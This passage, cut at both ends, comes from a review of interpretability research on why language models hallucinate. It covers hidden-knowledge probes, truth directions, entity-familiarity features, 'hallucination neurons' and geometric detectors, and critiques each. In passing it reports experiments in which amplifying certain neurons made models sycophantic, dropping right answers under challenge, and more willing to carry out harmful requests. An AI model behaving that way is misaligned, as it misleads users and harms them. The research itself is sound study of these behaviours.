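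The researchers also copied smaller parts of the later layers. The parts that process each position separately recovered the right token in 50.0% to 90.0% of cases. The attention parts recovered it in 24.4% to 64.0%, but in six of the eight models this was not reliably better than copying attention outputs from a different question. Copying outputs from the middle layers helped too, so the experiment doesn't show where the model stores the fact. The successful run may already have determined the answer by the later layers, and copying their outputs may only transfer it.

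These pairs are the study's clearest cases of a model having the right answer but not choosing it, and they make up fewer than one in ten of the questions. But the formats differed only in layout and a line of instructions, so rewording the questions might reveal more such cases.

An edit that doesn't use the right answer can also correct some errors. *Before the Word* (2026) reports an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where a certain writer was born. The models identified the intermediate entity (the country, in this example) in early layers but completed the second step late. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the errors, possibly because it left more layers for the second step. Missing knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation for the corrected errors,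 though the experiment covered only this kind of question.

### Answers a model can recognise but doesn't produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as how often a right answer scores higher than a plausible wrong one, across all such pairs. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or from a probe on its internal vectors. If the probe ranks the answers better than every output-based score, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

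One question in the study was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and its generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

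Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions, or about a sixth of those on which sampling had failed. For the rest, the probe gives no sign of full knowledge, and the models may simply not know many of the answers. A few of the successes could also be luck, since a random ranking would put the right answer above nine wrong ones a tenth of the time.

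Ranking the answers to one question is a stricter test than judging single statements. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe might mark "BMW" as doubtful just because the model is uncertain, even if the model has no information in favour of Volvo. Much of the evidence in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is about single answers. Its probes use the internal vector at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut, to predict whether that answer is right. On trivia questions, a probe at the exact answer in a Mistral model scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 71% for a probe at the end of the response.

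However, when a probe trained on one kind of task was tested on a different kind, it predicted correctness no better than scores based on output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a particular skill. They also report that probes can sometimes pick out the right answer to a question the model usually gets wrong, which is closer to what Gekhman and colleagues measured.

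Another way to test for recognition is to give the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a different paper with the same main title, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Ruscio and Thompson's edit also fixes the first token and lets the model generate the rest, and its results, 30.5% to 38.0%, fall in the same range.

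The hint gives away some of the answer. Many people would guess Paris if told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P. Sok and colleagues therefore also tried wrong starts of the same type, such as L for London, to which the model had given about the same probability as the right start. In four models, the continuation was more confident after the right start 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the models have some information about the right answer, but often not much. Searching for a start without the hint helped Llama 3.1 8B little, because the model was usually more confident after its own wrong start than after the right one.

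### Stored facts in larger models

Most of these experiments need access to internal vectors, so they use fairly small open models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only model outputs, so it could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the 13 models it tested on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the passage that leads up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction.

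The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. Thinking before answering reduced the share they couldn't recall to 11% or 12%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

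The definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowing. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tests that include a helpful passage, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. The passages average more than 100 words, and some may help the model work out the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

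Calderon and colleagues also reinterpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. The models were worse at answering reversed questions, but no worse at choosing the answer from four options, so the researchers infer that the models have the association in both directions. But choosing the right option doesn't require both directions. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall the club, which is the direction it learned.

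### Does "decodable" mean "known"?

Failing to produce an answer doesn't rule out knowing it, since people say they know a name that is on the tip of their tongue. They can usually recognize the name when they hear it, and reject others, without being told which is right. But to look for an answer inside a language model, researchers have to train a probe on right answers, and the model may not use what the probe detects.

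Ruscio and Thompson have some evidence that the models use what the logit lens reads. In readable failures, they removed the right token's direction at the layer where the answer was most readable. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. However, each layer adds to the residual stream, so any component that points towards a token in a middle layer will tend to raise that token's final logit. The effect shows that the information reaches the readout, but the information could be partial, such as that the person was French.

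A more direct test would use facts that researchers had kept out of a model's training data. If a reader found the answers to questions about those facts as often as it finds the answers to ordinary questions the model gets wrong, its success would reflect good guesses and partial information more than memory. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

Ruscio and Thompson avoid the word "know" and say only that a particular reader can decode an answer. That seems right for their readable failures, since ranking the right answer above eight decoys is an easy test. Ranking it above every wrong answer the model generates is better evidence, though it still depends on a probe. "Known" fits best when the model reliably gives the right answer under some ordinary prompt, as in the six-out-of-six test that Simhi and colleagues used. By that standard, models sometimes get known facts wrong,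 but most of the readable failures remain unclassified.

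## Does a model represent what is true and what it does not know?

A model that has stored a fact can still give a wrong answer. It could avoid some of these errors if its internal vectors indicated that a statement was false, or that it had learned too little about a subject to answer. These two signals differ because a statement about a familiar city can be false, as in "Paris is in Peru", and a statement about a village that never appeared in the training data can be true.

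### Finding a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a signal of truth in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using short true and false statements built from templates, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada".

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where such a signal might be. They asked a model to label the statement about Chicago as true or false, and replaced its vectors with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. The label depended on vectors at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. The vectors at the name probably just identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. They therefore focused on the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but doesn't yet have to answer.

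They then averaged the vectors of the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

To classify a new statement, the probe subtracts the overall average from the statement's vector and takes the dot product of the result with θ, which is also how a logit is computed. If the dot product is positive, the probe labels the statement "true".

This procedure picks up any difference between the two groups. Suppose one coordinate measures how closely the city and country are associated, and a second, weaker one measures truth.

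| Statement | Association | Truth | Score with θ = (6, 2) | Score with θ = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | −3 | −1 | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | 3 | −1 | 16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Peru | −3 | 1 | −16 | 2 |

The first two statements alone give θ = (6, 2). That direction mostly measures association, so it misclassifies both negated statements. With all four statements, the association cancels out and θ = (0, 2), which classifies all four correctly. Llama 2 13B behaved somewhat like this. Plain and negated statements needed opposite directions in its early layers, but the directions lined up in later layers. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites also transferred better to other sets of statements.

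To test whether the model uses such a direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the vectors at the end of false statements and checked whether the model now labelled them true. They took θ from statements about cities and tried it on statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Let D be the average probability of the label TRUE minus that of FALSE. The size of the effect is

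(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.59 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. This was the result in Llama 2 13B with a direction from plain and negated city statements. Subtracting θ from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the Spanish statements about equally well but had effects of only 0.33 for false statements and 0.52 for true ones. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects.

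Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their directions measured only how probable a text is. They trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are improbable text. For example, "France" is a likely next word after "Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. So the truth directions contain something besides probability. The intervention results are harder to interpret, because shifting vectors along the probability direction also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so a shift along either direction could have changed the labels, and negated statements would have made a better test.

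### Negation, new topics and new tasks

Later studies tested these directions on harder material. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both. Whether a truth direction also works for negated statements therefore depends partly on the layer.

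Whether a model uses the truth it represents also depends on its training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six models whether negated city statements were true. He tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. Two of the base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, did badly, and Apertus tended to favour the false statements. But probes on the internal vectors separated the true negated statements from the false ones perfectly. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth but failed to use it.

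That conclusion is too quick, because a probe trained only on statements containing "not" can succeed without any signal for truth. The true statements are those whose city and country don't belong together, so the probe can detect the association and reverse it. Laubrock's own follow-up suggests the same, since probes trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in both base models. After the models were fine-tuned on example dialogues, probes trained the same way ranked them in the right order, clearly in Apertus and more weakly in OLMo 2, and both models' answers improved. Copying the vectors of the statement's own words from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement as well as how it answers. In Apertus, the same kind of copying transferred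 at most 23%.

Truth directions transfer less well when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the vectors for the longer lists contained some information about the right answer, but in a different direction from the shorter lists. Probes trained on one-step sums also did worse on sums with two and three steps. The researchers didn't check whether the models could solve these problems, and a model that can't count the German cities can't represent whether the statement is true.

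The truth direction can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise found, across several model families, that truth probes performed worse after superficial changes to how statements were presented.

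Other studies look at whether an answer is correct rather than whether a statement in the prompt is true. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on a mixture of tasks performed substantially worse on a task left out of the mixture, in every case. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions from general science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. In five models with up to eight billion parameters, no pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17.

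But low cosine similarity can be misleading. Suppose two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, but if the model's vectors vary only in the first coordinate, both probes classify everything identically. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors in their data varied appreciably along fewer than 100 directions of an 8,192-dimensional space. They therefore weighted the similarity of two probes by how much the vectors vary along each direction. The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

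Ying and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They failed, with AUROCs around 0.55, on sycophancy, where the model had abandoned its own answer for the one the user preferred. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones.

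But a probe trained on every kind of data might find a general direction only by adding several specific ones together, as Ying and colleagues note. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* used a stricter test, leaving one task out of training, and the probes failed it. The specific directions also worked better in interventions. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, pushing along them raised the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and they mostly strengthened answers the model was already more likely to give.

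### Truth or common assertion?

Negated statements can distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks association or the probability of a text, but not from one that tracks what people commonly assert. Most people who write about Paris say it is in France, so a direction that measured whether texts generally support a claim would pass every test on city statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief with their simple, uncontroversial statements.

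Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo never existed. The statement is true only according to *The Lord of the Rings* and the people who write about it. If a probe trained on chemistry and geography also accepts this statement, it may be detecting what texts agree on rather than what is true.

To test whether a direction tracks truth or common assertion, researchers could train a small model on an invented world in which a false claim appears often in unreliable documents and the true one appears rarely in reliable ones. A truth direction learned from other facts should score the rare claim higher, while a direction for common assertion should score the frequent one higher. The training text would need to contain enough evidence for the model to infer which documents are reliable, since the model has no other source of information. Popular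 misconceptions would be an easier test, but only those that the model rejects when asked. If the model has learned a misconception, a probe that marks the false claim as true may still be correctly detecting what the model represents as true.

Some probes meant to detect correct answers may instead detect familiarity with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers based on something the model has learned about the subject from those unconnected with it. In the first kind, a model might give the city where a politician built her career as her birthplace. The model produces such an answer through the same recall process as a correct one, with similar internal states. On these errors, existing detectors had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 in a Llama model. False answers unconnected with the subject were easier to distinguish from true ones. The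 paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and give little indication of whether the answer is true.

### Recognising a name

Familiarity could still be useful, because a model that doesn't recognise a name could decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

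The researchers then steered the models by pushing their internal vectors along these features. Pushing towards "unknown" made a model refuse questions about entities it knew, while pushing towards "known" made it invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The features also disrupted the parts of attention in later layers that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training used a signal already present in the base model.

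Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuit favours declining to answer unless features for known entities suppress that default. As an invented example of how this can go wrong, suppose someone asks where a person was born. The score for declining starts at 5 and falls by the strength of the known-name signal, and softmax compares the result with the score of the best-supported city.

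| Person | Known-name signal | Score for declining | Best-supported city | Chance of naming a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 4 | 1 | Warsaw, 6 | 99% |
| An invented name | 0 | 5 | London, 2 | 5% |
| A minor actor in many cast lists | 4 | 1 | London, 2 | 73% |

The model has no more information about the actor's birthplace than about the invented person's. In both cases London is the top guess only because it is a common birthplace. But the actor's name is familiar from cast lists, and that familiarity is enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so it usually answers London.

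Anthropic's researchers suggest that faulty suppression of this kind causes many hallucinations. The steering experiments make this plausible because they show that a known-name signal can make a model invent an answer, but they don't show how often this happens without steering. Researchers could test this by weakening the known-name signal in a large sample of ordinary wrong answers and counting how many become refusals, while checking that the model still answers questions it previously got right.

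The circuit also can't explain every error. When a model says that a trunk in a forest is an automobile part, the error doesn't involve an unfamiliar name. A familiar name is also only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact, just as a person may recognise an actor without knowing where he was born.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes when it processes each position separately. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. For each neuron, they measured its contribution relative to the layer's whole output while the model wrote the key words of the answer. They then trained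 a classifier with a penalty for each neuron it used, so that it kept only a few.

In six models, the classifier kept about 0.001% to 0.035% of the neurons. The table shows how often it correctly identified hallucinations using these neurons and, in brackets, using the same number of randomly chosen ones. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

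| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in every case except invented things in Llama 3.1 8B, where the classifier did worse than chance. Random neurons also scored well above chance in many cases, so information about hallucination seems to be spread widely through the network.

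Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as a question about cats' feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a right answer when challenged, and carry out harmful requests. The trend was uneven, and in Gemma 3 4B one kind of compliance rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so sacrifices truth or safety. On this view, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what they seem to be asking for. But some compliance is useful, since a model should follow the text in the prompt when it summarises a document.

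Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed the selected neurons less than most others. The signal therefore appears to come from learning to predict text. The same neurons may have had a different effect before post-training, so this doesn't mean that the base models already tended to please users.

Follow-up studies have given more support to the claim that neuron activity can predict hallucinations than to the idea that a few special neurons are responsible. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They could again predict hallucinations, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on one set of general questions. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they examined were strongly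 correlated with neurons the classifier had left out. When they trained the classifier on different examples, it often selected different neurons, as one would expect if many neurons carry much the same information.

Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with a fall to 48.2% when they switched off random neurons from the same layers. They treat the fall as confirmation that the selected neurons have a causal effect, but if these neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. The fall could still fit the idea of over-compliance, because their scoring counts a refusal as wrong, and a less compliant model might refuse more often. They would need to report refusals and false answers separately to settle this.

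In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with three to eight billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task used in training and 0.563 on the others. Some of the tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or finding security flaws in code, involve mistakes quite unlike ordinary hallucination, which may partly explain the drop. Gao and colleagues got their strongest results in their largest models, and neither follow-up tested models that large.

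### Does anything inside a model track truth?

Distance between vectors doesn't separate true statements from false ones, but for simple facts some directions do. In the middle layers of several models, a single direction sorts both plain and negated statements correctly, which neither association nor the probability of the text could do. In Llama 2, shifting the vectors along such directions also changed whether the model called a statement true. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a language model tracks truth, unless "truth" means more than the ability to sort statements this way. (Whether a model has anything that can be true or false in the philosophical sense is a separate question.)

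The evidence doesn't show that models have a general truth detector either. The directions may reflect what texts agree on, and they often fail on new tasks. They also have much more effect when a model judges a finished statement than when it supplies an answer. Few of the experiments show the truth signal influencing which token comes next, so a model might label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false and still write "Sydney" when asked for the capital.

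The familiarity signal has a clearer effect on what a model writes, since steering it can make the model refuse to answer or invent an answer. But the signal affects whether the model answers, and the model can still answer falsely about a familiar subject. If a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, neither signal reliably stops it from guessing.

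## Can hallucinations be recognised by their geometry, and does that show the cause?

Some researchers look for signs of hallucination in how vectors are arranged, such as whether they cluster or scatter. Some get these vectors by running a model's finished answers through a separate encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors, while others take them from inside the model that wrote the answers. Only vectors from inside the model bear directly on how it organises what it has learned, because a separate encoder would give a sentence the same vector even if a person had written it.

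### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that has no firm answer to a question will often give a different one when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They had a model answer each question ten times and used a second language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

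H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the groups. The table applies it to three invented sets of ten answers about the capital of Australia, in which no two answers have the same wording.

| Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 2.30 | 0 |
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| 10 Sydney | 2.30 | 0 |

Semantic entropy can identify a set of answers with mixed meanings, but it can't distinguish ten right answers from ten identical mistakes, so it misses popular misconceptions that a model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

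Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the token sequences and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final internal vector. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

Detectors that read internal vectors have also been poorly evaluated. Many studies counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with a reference answer. A long correct answer can fail that test, so a detector that responds to length looks better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored several detectors using GPT-4o mini as the judge, which agreed with people much better than word overlap did. One of them, EigenScore, measures how consistent the internal vectors are across several answers. On a Mistral model's answers to search questions, EigenScore's AUROC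 fell from 0.873 to 0.669, and semantic entropy's fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Simple rules based on answer length sometimes matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

Results from 2026 are not much better. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes on internal vectors predicted failures about as well as the model's output confidence did, a modest result given that the probes had access to the model's internals. Transfer also remains poor, as it was for the neuron classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi tested.

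### Do wrong answers scatter more than right ones?

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (February 2026), Ricco, Onofri and colleagues studied the geometry of repeated answers to the same question. They asked ten base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won the Tour de France. Each model answered each question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as right or hallucinated, and a separate sentence encoder turned it into a 384-dimensional vector.

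For each question, the researchers measured the distances between right answers (D_GG), between hallucinated answers (D_HH), and between one of each (D_GH). They then compared the averages:

R = 2D_GH / (D_GG + D_HH)

If R is 1, answers of different kinds are no further apart than answers of the same kind. The average R was 1.13, so the two groups overlapped heavily. But right answers tended to lie closer together than hallucinated ones. To check that this was not chance, the researchers measured how much the two sets of distances differed, then shuffled the labels and measured again. The difference averaged 1.02 with the real labels and 0.34 with the shuffled ones.

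They then looked for the direction that best separated the two groups relative to the spread within each. Along that direction, the average R rose to 7.26. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it appears, because they used the labels to choose the direction. With at most 150 answers and 384 coordinates, some direction will separate the groups under almost any labelling, including a random one. The method limits this overfitting, but the paper doesn't report R for a direction fitted to shuffled labels.

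Classifying answers that the researchers had held back is a fairer test. The method classified 87.2% of them correctly on average. However, most of the answers were wrong, so a rule that labels every answer as hallucinated also does well.

| Model | Accuracy of labelling every answer "hallucinated" | Accuracy of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9% | 86.1% |
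| Yi 1.5 9B | 86.9% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.4% | 85.2% |
| Average of all ten models | 80.9% | 87.2% |

The paper's headline result is an F1 score of 90.7%, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method flags. Flagging every answer would score about 89%. The method does detect some difference between right and wrong answers, most clearly in Phi-4, but for Mistral it is no better than flagging every answer.

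The scatter of the wrong answers may also have a simpler explanation. When the question is who won a race, the right answers all give the same name, but the wrong answers often name different people. People's answers to quiz questions would probably show the same pattern if they were run through the encoder.

Ricco and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate mainly because they fail to retrieve knowledge, not because they lack it. But they kept only questions that a model got right at least five times and wrong at least five times. A model that knew the names of the leading cyclists and guessed among them could easily be right five times in 150.

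The separating direction was also specific to each question and model, and the researchers didn't test whether it worked on other questions. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the models' own internal vectors, using models that answer questions about images. The hallucination signal wasn't close to one-dimensional in any of them.

### Three types of error on a map of clusters

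Another February 2026 paper, Korun's *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes that three types of error occur in different places in the embedding space. In the first, the prompt is vague and the model drifts towards common, generic words near the centre. In the second, the model settles on a cluster that makes sense in itself but doesn't fit the context, such as money when "bank" means a riverbank. In the third, the prompt combines ideas that never occurred together in training, and no cluster matches the combination.

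The data are the input embeddings of 11 transformers, which Korun sorted into 40 clusters with k-means. Cluster cohesion, β, is the average over tokens of

similarity to the token's own cluster centre − mean similarity to the other centres

Across the models, the two similarities averaged 0.50 and 0.29, a difference of 0.21. β was above zero in all 11 models, which Korun takes as evidence that the clusters are real. But k-means puts each token with a nearby centre, so even random vectors would give a positive β. The β from clustering vectors with shuffled coordinates would have been a better baseline than zero.

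A larger problem is that the paper examines no hallucinations. It measures input embeddings, which don't depend on the prompt, and nine of the 11 models are encoders such as BERT, which aren't built to write text. Korun acknowledges that the measurements establish only preconditions for the taxonomy.

Korun then tested the taxonomy itself in *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), using GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Each type had 15 prompts, such as "The" for drift, "The bank announced record levels of" for the wrong cluster, and "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups" for a gap. The method assigned 29.5% of the generated tokens to the intended type when it used their input embeddings, and 18.5% when it used the model's last internal vectors. Many tokens fitted no type. A sorter that ignored the prompts but used each category as often as the method did would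 have scored about 28% and 18%.

The gap prompts differed from the others in one respect, leading to tokens with longer embeddings in all 20 runs of the experiment. Korun attributes this to rarer words, so the difference may come from the topic rather than from hallucination. The experiment compares kinds of prompt rather than true and false output, and it is hard to say what a false continuation of "The" would be.

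A second follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), shows how fragile such results can be. Korun rescaled the internal vectors so that they varied equally in every direction, then found a measure that differed between the types in 90% of runs with 15 prompts per type. With 30 prompts per type, it differed in only 5%. Running the original experiment 20 times hadn't exposed the problem, because every run used the same prompts. Another measure, similarity to the nearest cluster centre, still separated wrong-cluster prompts from gap prompts in 8 of 20 runs after correction for multiple tests. Drift and wrong-cluster prompts remained nearly indistinguishable.

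### When two next tokens are almost equally likely

Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, a paper from May, does use a model's internal vectors as it writes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the final internal vector may point between them, but the program has to choose one. The next step receives only the chosen token's embedding, so Modenbach argues that some information is lost. (The loss is probably smaller than this suggests, because attention can still read vectors from earlier positions.)

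The size of this sampling error depends on the final vector z, the embeddings v₁ and v₂ of the two likeliest tokens, and their probabilities p₁ and p₂:

A = 4z ∧ (p₁v₁) ∧ (p₂v₂)

The wedge product, ∧, gives the volume and orientation of a slanted box whose edges are the three vectors. The box is large when the vectors point in clearly different directions and both tokens are likely. The factor 4p₁p₂ is 1 when each token has a probability of 50%, and 0.36 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%.

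Modenbach collected 4,000 points in a Qwen model's reasoning about chess positions where swapping the two most likely tokens changed the move the model recommended. In one case, the move changed when the model wrote "step" instead of "position" early in its analysis. Modenbach derived a small rotation from A, applied it to an internal vector from a middle layer, and compared the resulting change with the directions of 737 probes for features such as "my knight is on f3".

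The changes formed groups associated with different parts of the board. Two directions accounted for 53.9% of their variation, compared with 34.8% for random rotations of the same size. This difference makes it unlikely that just any rotation would produce the same structure.

Another result is less convincing. In the Qwen model, the change matched the probes more strongly for more valuable kinds of piece, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In a Mistral model that Modenbach had reserved as a check, the printed correlation is −0.90. That would mean the match was weaker for more valuable pieces, yet the paper describes the two relationships as similar. Both correlations are based on only five kinds of piece.

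The chess example also leaves the connection with hallucination open. No one labelled the model's statements as true or false, and both tokens may lead to reasonable moves. Like semantic entropy, the size of the box reflects how undecided the model is, not whether it is wrong, so the box would be small for a falsehood to which the model gave a probability of 99%.

### What would turn a mark into a cause?

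A pattern that predicts hallucinations does not necessarily cause them, so *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a direction that predicts truth as only a candidate for intervention. The intervention must also do more than disrupt the model. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, the probes had detected the format of the task, and steering along the directions they found had effects comparable to those of random perturbations.

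Even an experiment that changes internal vectors can be ambiguous. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) repeatedly sampled a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 61 prompts, 27 of which produced both right and wrong answers. Akarlar then copied internal vectors between right and wrong runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layers, a vector from a wrong run turned 87.5% of right runs wrong, but a vector from a right run corrected only 33.3% of wrong ones. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

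However, when Akarlar sampled these prompts again, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If a patch only disrupted a correct run and the model then answered as it usually does, most answers would therefore become wrong. The control patches tested only whether wrong runs could be repaired, and a vector from another prompt repaired them 12.5% of the time. Patching an unrelated vector into correct runs would show how much of the damage is specific to hallucination. Each result also comes from only 24 trials on eight prompts.

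Wrong answers often differ from right ones in length and topic, so researchers need to control for both. They can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for length, and check that the pattern remains. They also need to test the same direction on new datasets and larger models. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) fixes its reference points on 70% of each dataset and tests them on the other 30%. This prevents the method from memorising the test examples, but both parts may share the dataset's quirks.

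By these standards, the three geometric studies do as follows.

| Study | Vectors measured | Intervention | Length and topic | New data and models |
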